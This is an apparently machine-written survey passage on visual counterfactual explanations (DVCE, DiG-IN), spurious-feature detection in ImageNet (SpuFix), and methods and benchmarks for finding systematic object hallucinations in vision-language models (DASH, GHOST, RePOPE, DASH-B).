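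$$P(w)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if the angle between } v \text{ and } w \text{ is at most } \alpha\\[2pt] \langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$u=\cos(\alpha)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}+\sin(\alpha)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$, and $\langle u,w\rangle$ is the inner product. The vector $u$ has length 1 and lies on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to $w$.

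For a two-dimensional example, let the axis be $v=(1,0)$ and let $w$ be a unit vector 80° away from it, so $w=(0.174,\,0.985)$. Then $u=(\cos 30°,\,\sin 30°)=(0.866,\,0.5)$. The inner product is $\cos 50°=0.643$, and the projection is $0.643\,u=(0.557,\,0.321)$. Its first component is positive, so a small step in this direction raises the explained classifier's confidence in the target class. The paper states that this is always the case, but under the formula the step lowers the confidence if the two gradients are more than 120° apart, because the inner product is then negative.

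Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the sparse method and with Blended Diffusion, an existing image-editing technique that they adapted for the comparison. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Twenty researchers also rated the pictures.

| Measure | DVCE | Sparse method | Blended Diffusion |
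|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| Mean confidence in the target class | 93.2% | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| $l_{1.5}$ distance from the original | 293 | 139 | 722 |
| Rated as showing meaningful class features | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Rated realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Rated subtle but understandable | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion's high realism rating is partly misleading, because the method sometimes left the photograph almost unchanged. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the sparse method, which ran with a budget of 150 instead of the 50 used for the image-quality scores in its own paper. More importantly, all these figures come from a robust classifier, for which DVCE does not need the cone projection. The evidence that DVCE can explain ordinary classifiers consists of example pictures.

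#### Whose features appear in the picture?

A generated picture may reflect the diffusion model or the robust helper instead of the classifier it is meant to explain. Because the group was aware of this risk, both earlier papers avoided image generators so that the pictures would show only what the classifier had learned. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) later raised this objection to such methods in general in *Looking in the Mirror*, arguing that they neglect the classifier's own features and decision boundaries.

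To limit the diffusion model's influence, Augustin and colleagues used one trained without class labels, so that information about the target class has to come from the classifiers. Much of what a viewer sees, however, probably comes from the robust helper classifier. If its gradient is between 30° and 120° away from the explained classifier's gradient, the class-guidance step points exactly 30° away from the latter. The explained classifier's gradient alone had produced almost no visible change, and class features were often missing when the angle was limited to 15° or less.

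Augustin and colleagues chose 30° as a small angle that still gave visible features. They also tried different robust models on two photographs, and the results varied no more than between random seeds. This test is weak because robust models trained on the same images may share biases.

The "granny smith" class provides better evidence. DVCE again produced the text-like marks for the robust network that had shown them earlier. It did not produce them for two ordinary networks, ConvNeXt and Swin, even though the paper's standard helper is that same robust network. At least in this case, the helper's error did not carry over into their explanations.

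Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) object in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that existing diffusion methods depend on separate classifiers that must work on noisy images. This criticism applies less directly to DVCE, which gives its classifiers an estimate of the finished image. Neither classifier needs training on noise, but DVCE does need the additional robust model.

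### Spurious features in ImageNet

The researchers had found the watermark by chance while looking at counterfactuals. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes systematically. Augustin was the second of four authors, and the paper appeared at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023.

They were looking for harmful spurious features, meaning those that make a classifier choose a class even when the class object is absent. They began with a robust ResNet50, whose last layer before the decision has 2,048 values. For each class they applied principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of data varies, to these values as weighted for that class across its training images. This splits the score of class $k$, from which the network computes its probability, into a sum:

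$$f_k(x)=c_k+\sum_{l=1}^{2048}\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

where $c_k$ is a constant and $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$. A component often corresponds to a subgroup of the training images, such as hummingbirds at a feeder.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the researchers altered a plain grey image to maximise the component's contribution. They kept the ten pictures per class for which the network's confidence was highest. A person then examined each picture alongside the five training images in which the component was strongest and heat maps of the regions responsible. They marked the component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently contained the same thing, and the heat maps highlighted it.

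Labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. One of them was the bird feeder for the class "hummingbird", which is visible in about 15% of that class's training images. Several networks classified photographs of feeders without a bird as hummingbirds, even when a bee, which has its own ImageNet class, was sitting on the feeder.

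To measure the effect, Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. It covers 100 of the features, each with 75 real photographs that show the feature but not the class object. Using real photographs largely avoids the objection to generated pictures, which here only help to find candidates. The score is an AUC, here the probability that the classifier gives the class a higher probability for a real test image of that class than for a photograph of the feature alone. A classifier that ignores the feature should score 1.

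Their proposed fix, SpuFix, removes the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class score:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\,0\}$$

where $S_k$ is the set of components marked as spurious for class $k$. It needs no retraining. To apply it to another network, the researchers look for the direction in that network's features that varies most closely with the original component across the training images.

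| Network | Additional training data | Accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | none | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | none | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

An AUC of 0.803 means that an image with the feature alone scores higher for the class than a real example about one time in five. Training on ImageNet-21k helped. It is a larger collection with many more classes, including some for spurious objects such as bird feeders. SpuFix improved every network in the table and lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on all but the robust ResNet50, which lost 0.6. The gains were small on the most accurate networks, so most of their dependence on these features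 remains.

The test set contains only photographs that at least two of four chosen networks had already misclassified, so it is harder than a random sample of feeders or flowers. The scores therefore do not measure how often such errors happen in practice.

Later work supports the finding by Neuhaus and colleagues that graffiti is a shortcut for "freight car". In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) examined a newer network that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They ranked image features by how often changing them reversed the network's decision. Graffiti came third, behind rail tracks in second place, a previously unreported shortcut.

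### DiG-IN

DVCE needs a robust classifier and a diffusion model for the particular dataset. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) removed both requirements by using Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image model. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024.

DVCE adjusts the image during denoising, whereas DiG-IN optimises the generator's inputs. These are the starting noise $z_T$, a numerical encoding of the text prompt $C_t$ for each of the $T$ steps, and a corresponding encoding of an empty prompt $\varnothing_t$. The denoising procedure contains no further randomness, so the inputs fully determine the final image $G$. The method can therefore compute how each input affects any score $S$ derived from a classifier, and search for

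$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\;S\big(G(z_T,(C_t),(\varnothing_t))\big)$$

Augustin and colleagues use a different score to find images on which two classifiers disagree about class $y$. They maximise $p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$, the difference between the probabilities that classifiers $f$ and $g$ give to that class. They compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with CLIP, a model that can classify an image by matching it to the names of the classes. The search produced images of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon", and stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge".

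Real photographs from a large web collection caused the same errors. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP mistook 14% of viaducts for steel arch bridges. A search limited to a fixed list of prompts could easily have missed such cases, because someone would have had to think of them first. DASH later applied optimised images to vision-language models.

To show what a single neuron responds to, the method uses the neuron's activation as the score. Four neurons all responded to water, but most strongly to different kinds of water. The method can also start from a real photograph and raise or lower a neuron's activation while preserving the main object. For "fiddler crab", raising one neuron's activation added sand and lowering it removed the sand. The classifier's confidence changed sharply in both cases, although the crab stayed almost the same.

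For counterfactuals, the method first finds inputs that reproduce the photograph. It then replaces the original class name in an automatically written caption, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach", and optimises the classifier's confidence while penalising changes to the background. In a user study, participants preferred the method's images to DVCE's in 59.5% of cases, preferred DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They found 76.0% of the method's images realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's.

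The new caption strengthens the earlier objection because Stable Diffusion starts drawing a cat before the classifier has any influence. For DVCE, Augustin and colleagues had deliberately chosen a generator without class information. They noted that the caption alone often gave low confidence and changed more than necessary, so they optimise further. This ensures that the classifier classifies the picture as a cat, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies on every visible change. The user study cannot show this either, since it measured how the pictures looked to people. The findings about CLIP are more secure because the researchers confirmed them on real photographs.

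### Speed and newer methods

Newer work mainly criticises the amount of computation these methods need. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) lists DVCE among the explainers that need repeated, compute-intensive gradient calculations. With the cone projection, DVCE took five minutes to produce six images, or about 0.02 images per second. The paper's alternative, DiDAE, changes one direction in the internal representation of a large pretrained network and converts the result back into an image, without computing gradients. In the extended paper, Bender and colleagues report 14.3 images per second on photographs of faces. The hardware and image sizes differ, but those differences can't explain such a large gap.

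The benchmarks in both papers leave out DVCE and DiG-IN, so there is no direct comparison of quality. The benchmarks' most useful measure is how much a classifier improves after retraining on the counterfactuals, which tests more than whether the pictures look convincing. On this measure, DiDAE did better on faces than SCE, the strongest gradient-based method in the benchmark, but worse on a simple synthetic task. On ImageNet, where the Tübingen group did most of its work, DiDAE often redrew the whole scene instead of making a small change.

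## Finding objects that vision-language models wrongly report

One error that vision-language models make is object hallucination, in which they report an object that is not in the image. This error is easy to define and check, but someone who cannot see the image, or who has too many images to look through, will probably not notice it.

Researchers usually measure these errors with small labelled collections. The best-known test, POPE, consists of questions about everyday objects in 500 photographs. Yifan Li and colleagues introduced it in 2023. A test of this size gives an average error rate, but it can't show whether a mistake on one photograph was an accident or would recur on hundreds of similar ones. It also covers only a short list of objects.

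*DASH* (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations), by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, presents an automatic search for recurring errors. It appeared at ICCV in 2025, with Augustin and Neuhaus as joint first authors.

### How the search works

The group's ImageNet study had found classifiers that mistook bird feeders for hummingbirds, so a hummingbird makes a convenient illustration. To find images in which a VLM wrongly reports one, the pipeline would work as follows:

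1. It produces queries for scenes that might mislead the VLM but contain no hummingbird, such as a feeder in an empty garden.
2. For each query, it retrieves similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images from the web.
3. It asks the VLM whether a hummingbird is visible in each image, and also runs a separate object detector. It keeps an image only if the VLM answers yes and the detector finds no hummingbird.
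4. It searches around each remaining image for more images like it, and again keeps those that mislead the VLM.
5. It groups the results into clusters of similar images.

The queries come from two sources. In DASH-LLM, a language model writes them as text. This method is simple, but it can only find scenes that a language model would associate with the object. A VLM may also wrongly report the object because of a texture or shape that nobody would think to describe.

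DASH-OPT uses the VLM's own responses to look for such cases. It generates an image with a diffusion model and adjusts that model's inputs to make the VLM more likely to answer yes, while keeping the detector's score for the object low. The method resembles DiG-IN, with a VLM in place of the classifier. Every adjustment requires running the diffusion model, the VLM and the detector, so Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model that produces an image in one step instead of many.

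The method uses the generated image only as a search query and returns real photographs, so it largely avoids the objection to the group's counterfactuals. If an optimised image misleads the VLM only because of an artefact of the generator, the search will find no real photographs that have the same effect.

A cluster is better evidence of a systematic error than a single image, because one failure could come from an odd crop or an unusual angle. If the VLM reports a hummingbird in 50 different pictures of feeders, the feeder is the likely cause, and a developer can expect more errors on similar pictures. But the cluster does not give the error rate, because the pipeline discards the images that the VLM gets right. The 50 failures could be most of the feeder pictures in the collection or a small fraction of them.

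### What DASH found

Augustin and colleagues ran the search for 380 object classes on three VLMs: PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google, and two versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT. They found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. That is an average of 17 clusters for each object on each model, with about 50 images per cluster.

These numbers depend on the detector, which can miss an object that is small or partly hidden, so the pipeline counts some correct VLM answers as hallucinations. A stricter threshold removes more of these cases but also discards more real errors. In a manual check, 5.2% of the images contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. If those shares hold for the whole collection, more than 820,000 of the 950,000 images are clear hallucinations, so detector mistakes cannot explain the result.

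The pipeline also misses some errors because it discards any picture that misleads both the detector and the VLM. It cannot find errors in kinds of scenes that are absent from ReLAION-5B or that no query reaches. A search that finds nothing for an object therefore does not show that the VLM is reliable on it. These gaps matter for anyone who wants to certify a model or compare how error-prone it is on two different objects. They do not weaken the main claim that systematic hallucinations exist in large numbers, because missed cases could only add to the total.

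### A faster search with generated images

The closest follow-up drops the real photographs. Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, criticised DASH-OPT as slow and demanding because so many models have to run during the optimisation. Their method starts from a photograph without the target object and optimises only its CLIP embedding, the list of numbers with which CLIP summarises an image. It minimises

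$$-\log p\big(\text{yes}\mid q,\Pi(c)\big)+\lambda_{\text{clip}}\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\cos(c,e_T)\big]+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\,\|c-c_0\|_2^2$$

where $c$ is the embedding, $c_0$ is its starting value and $q$ is the question about the object. A small network $\Pi$ converts the embedding into the form that the VLM uses for images. The vector $e_T$ is the embedding of a phrase $T$ such as "a photo of a knife", and the second term averages over several such phrases. The first term makes a false "yes" more likely, the second keeps the object itself out of the embedding, and the third keeps the result close to the original. The weights $\lambda_{\text{clip}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ set the balance.

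A diffusion model turns the embedding into a picture only after the optimisation, and a detector then rejects any picture in which it finds the object. One image takes about ten seconds on a single A100 processor, roughly a fifth of the time DASH needs.

GHOST started with 9,423 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and produced versions of 2,816 of them (29.9%) that misled Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran DASH on 118,000 COCO images, it found only 57 hallucinations with written queries and 42 with optimised ones.

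The gap is weak evidence of how well DASH performs its intended task, which Yazdan Parast and colleagues acknowledge is uncovering naturally occurring errors in very large collections. GHOST can create a misleading picture, whereas DASH has to find one that already exists, and COCO is more than 40,000 times smaller than ReLAION-5B. The COCO test also can't show which kind of query is better, because the counts are small and a finely tuned query has little advantage if the collection contains no similar images.

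In one GHOST example, the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several VLMs then reported a knife. This shows that a small change can mislead the models, but not how often users would see such a picture. DASH's photographs were already on the web, so users could come across them.

GHOST adds good evidence that different models share weaknesses. Of the images that misled Qwen2.5-VL, 66.5% also misled OpenAI's GPT-4o and 58.6% misled Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When people checked the Qwen2.5-VL images, 86.3% of their responses said the object was absent, so a minority of the models' apparent errors may be defensible answers.

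### DASH-B and the weaknesses of POPE

Augustin and colleagues also turned some of their results into a benchmark, DASH-B, which has 2,682 images and covers 70 objects. Half of the images contain the object in question, and the rest are images from the DASH pipeline that do not contain it but trigger hallucinations. The VLM has to answer yes or no to whether the object is in the image, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

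POPE has a similar format but a different way of selecting questions. Each of its 500 COCO photographs has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In the random version, the absent objects are drawn at random from COCO's 80 classes. The popular version uses the most common absent objects, and the adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Even the adversarial version relies on general statistics about objects, whereas DASH-B uses images that have misled VLMs.

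POPE's labels have problems too. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check every label. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% were labeled wrongly and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Of the questions labeled "no", 1.7% were labeled wrongly and 4.3% were ambiguous.

Correcting these errors changed the rankings. POPE ranks models by the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model reports. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models, while the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the random version, the number of false "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models, because many of them were correct according to the old labels.

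Researchers still use POPE, and label errors now account for many of the mistakes it records. In *SpecLook* (November 2026), a paper on choosing which parts of an image a model should examine, 234 of the system's quick answers were wrong according to POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, and 56 were still wrong.

Correcting the labels does not make the questions harder, however, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend DASH-B as a complement. The table shows a large difference between the two benchmarks. The RePOPE column is calculated from the published counts for all three versions combined. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

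| Model | Absent objects correctly denied, RePOPE | Absent objects correctly denied, DASH-B | Present objects reported, DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 77.0% | 95.7% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 86.1% | 57.3% | 97.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 96.1% | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 97.0% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Ovis2-8B | 95.0% | 44.8% | 98.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 94.6% | 31.0% | 98.6% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 96.6% | 26.4% | 97.7% |
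| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 90.1% | 10.4% | 96.9% |

PaliGemma-3B and LLaVA-NeXT should do badly on DASH-B, since the search targeted those models. The results for the InternVL and Ovis models and GPT-4o-mini are more informative because DASH did not search for their errors. GPT-4o-mini, the best model on the leaderboard, still reported an absent object in 23% of the misleading images. Larger models did not always do better. InternVL2.5-78B did worse on these images than both the 26B version and a LLaVA-OneVision model with half a billion weights, which correctly denied 60.2% of the absent objects.

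As with Spurious ImageNet, these images were selected for difficulty, so the scores do not show how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use.

### Training on the errors

Augustin and colleagues also fine-tuned PaliGemma on the images that had misled it, with "no" as the correct answer, and this reduced its object hallucinations. They included COCO photographs that do contain the objects, because a model trained only on "no" answers can learn to say "no" to every question.

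In *FINER*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how serious that risk is. They fine-tuned InternVL-3.5-8B to reproduce correct answers. When all the training questions had the answer "no", accuracy on RePOPE fell from 91.5% to 69.1%. Training on questions with both "yes" and "no" answers raised RePOPE accuracy slightly, from 91.5% to 92.2%, but accuracy on a harder test with several objects per question fell from 74.2% to 37.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to rate a correct answer above a wrong one, raised accuracy to 93.1% on RePOPE and 76.5% on the harder test.

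The side effects of fine-tuning can also be small. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on GHOST images with and without the objects, its POPE score rose from 88.7 to 93.2. Its score for answering general questions about images barely changed, and its captioning score fell from 72.8 to 71.5.

A model may still make systematic errors after such training. The training images come from a search on the model before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model may have other weaknesses. Finding them would require another search on that model.

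### Object hallucination in 2026

The DASH-B leaderboard stops at models from early 2025, and no DASH-B scores are known for the leading models of late 2026. The most recent independent results are from March 2026, when Xiao and colleagues tested several open models from 2025.

| Model | POPE | RePOPE | DASH-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.4% | 92.4% | 74.6% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 88.6% | 91.5% | 68.3% |
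| InternVL-3.5-14B | 89.5% | 91.8% | 55.8% |

The three models score almost the same on RePOPE but are nearly 19 points apart on DASH-B. InternVL-3.5-14B has the best POPE score of the three but is only slightly better than guessing on DASH-B, so a developer who relied on POPE alone would have picked the model most prone to these errors.

Xiao and colleagues also criticise both benchmarks for asking about only one object at a time. Real questions are often more detailed, and a false detail is easier to miss when the rest of the question is true. They asked InternVL-3.5-14B questions that each contained one false element, and lengthened the description around it. On one image collection, the share of correct "no" answers fell from about 80% for a single object to about 20% for the most detailed questions. DASH looks for misleading images but keeps the question fixed, so it would not find errors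 that depend on the wording.

It also does not separate the possible causes of an error. A VLM may fail to perceive what is in the picture, or its expectations about the scene may override what is visible. *DO-Bench* (2026) tests these causes separately by varying, for the same scene, either how strongly the accompanying text suggests an object or how clearly the image shows the evidence. Larger models and better image encoders often improved perception, but many models were still misled by their expectations. This may help explain why model size predicted performance on DASH-B so poorly, since the object would be plausible in many of its scenes.

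Broader tests from November 2026 suggest that vision is still a weak point of current models. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 image questions that people answer easily. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks. They found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.
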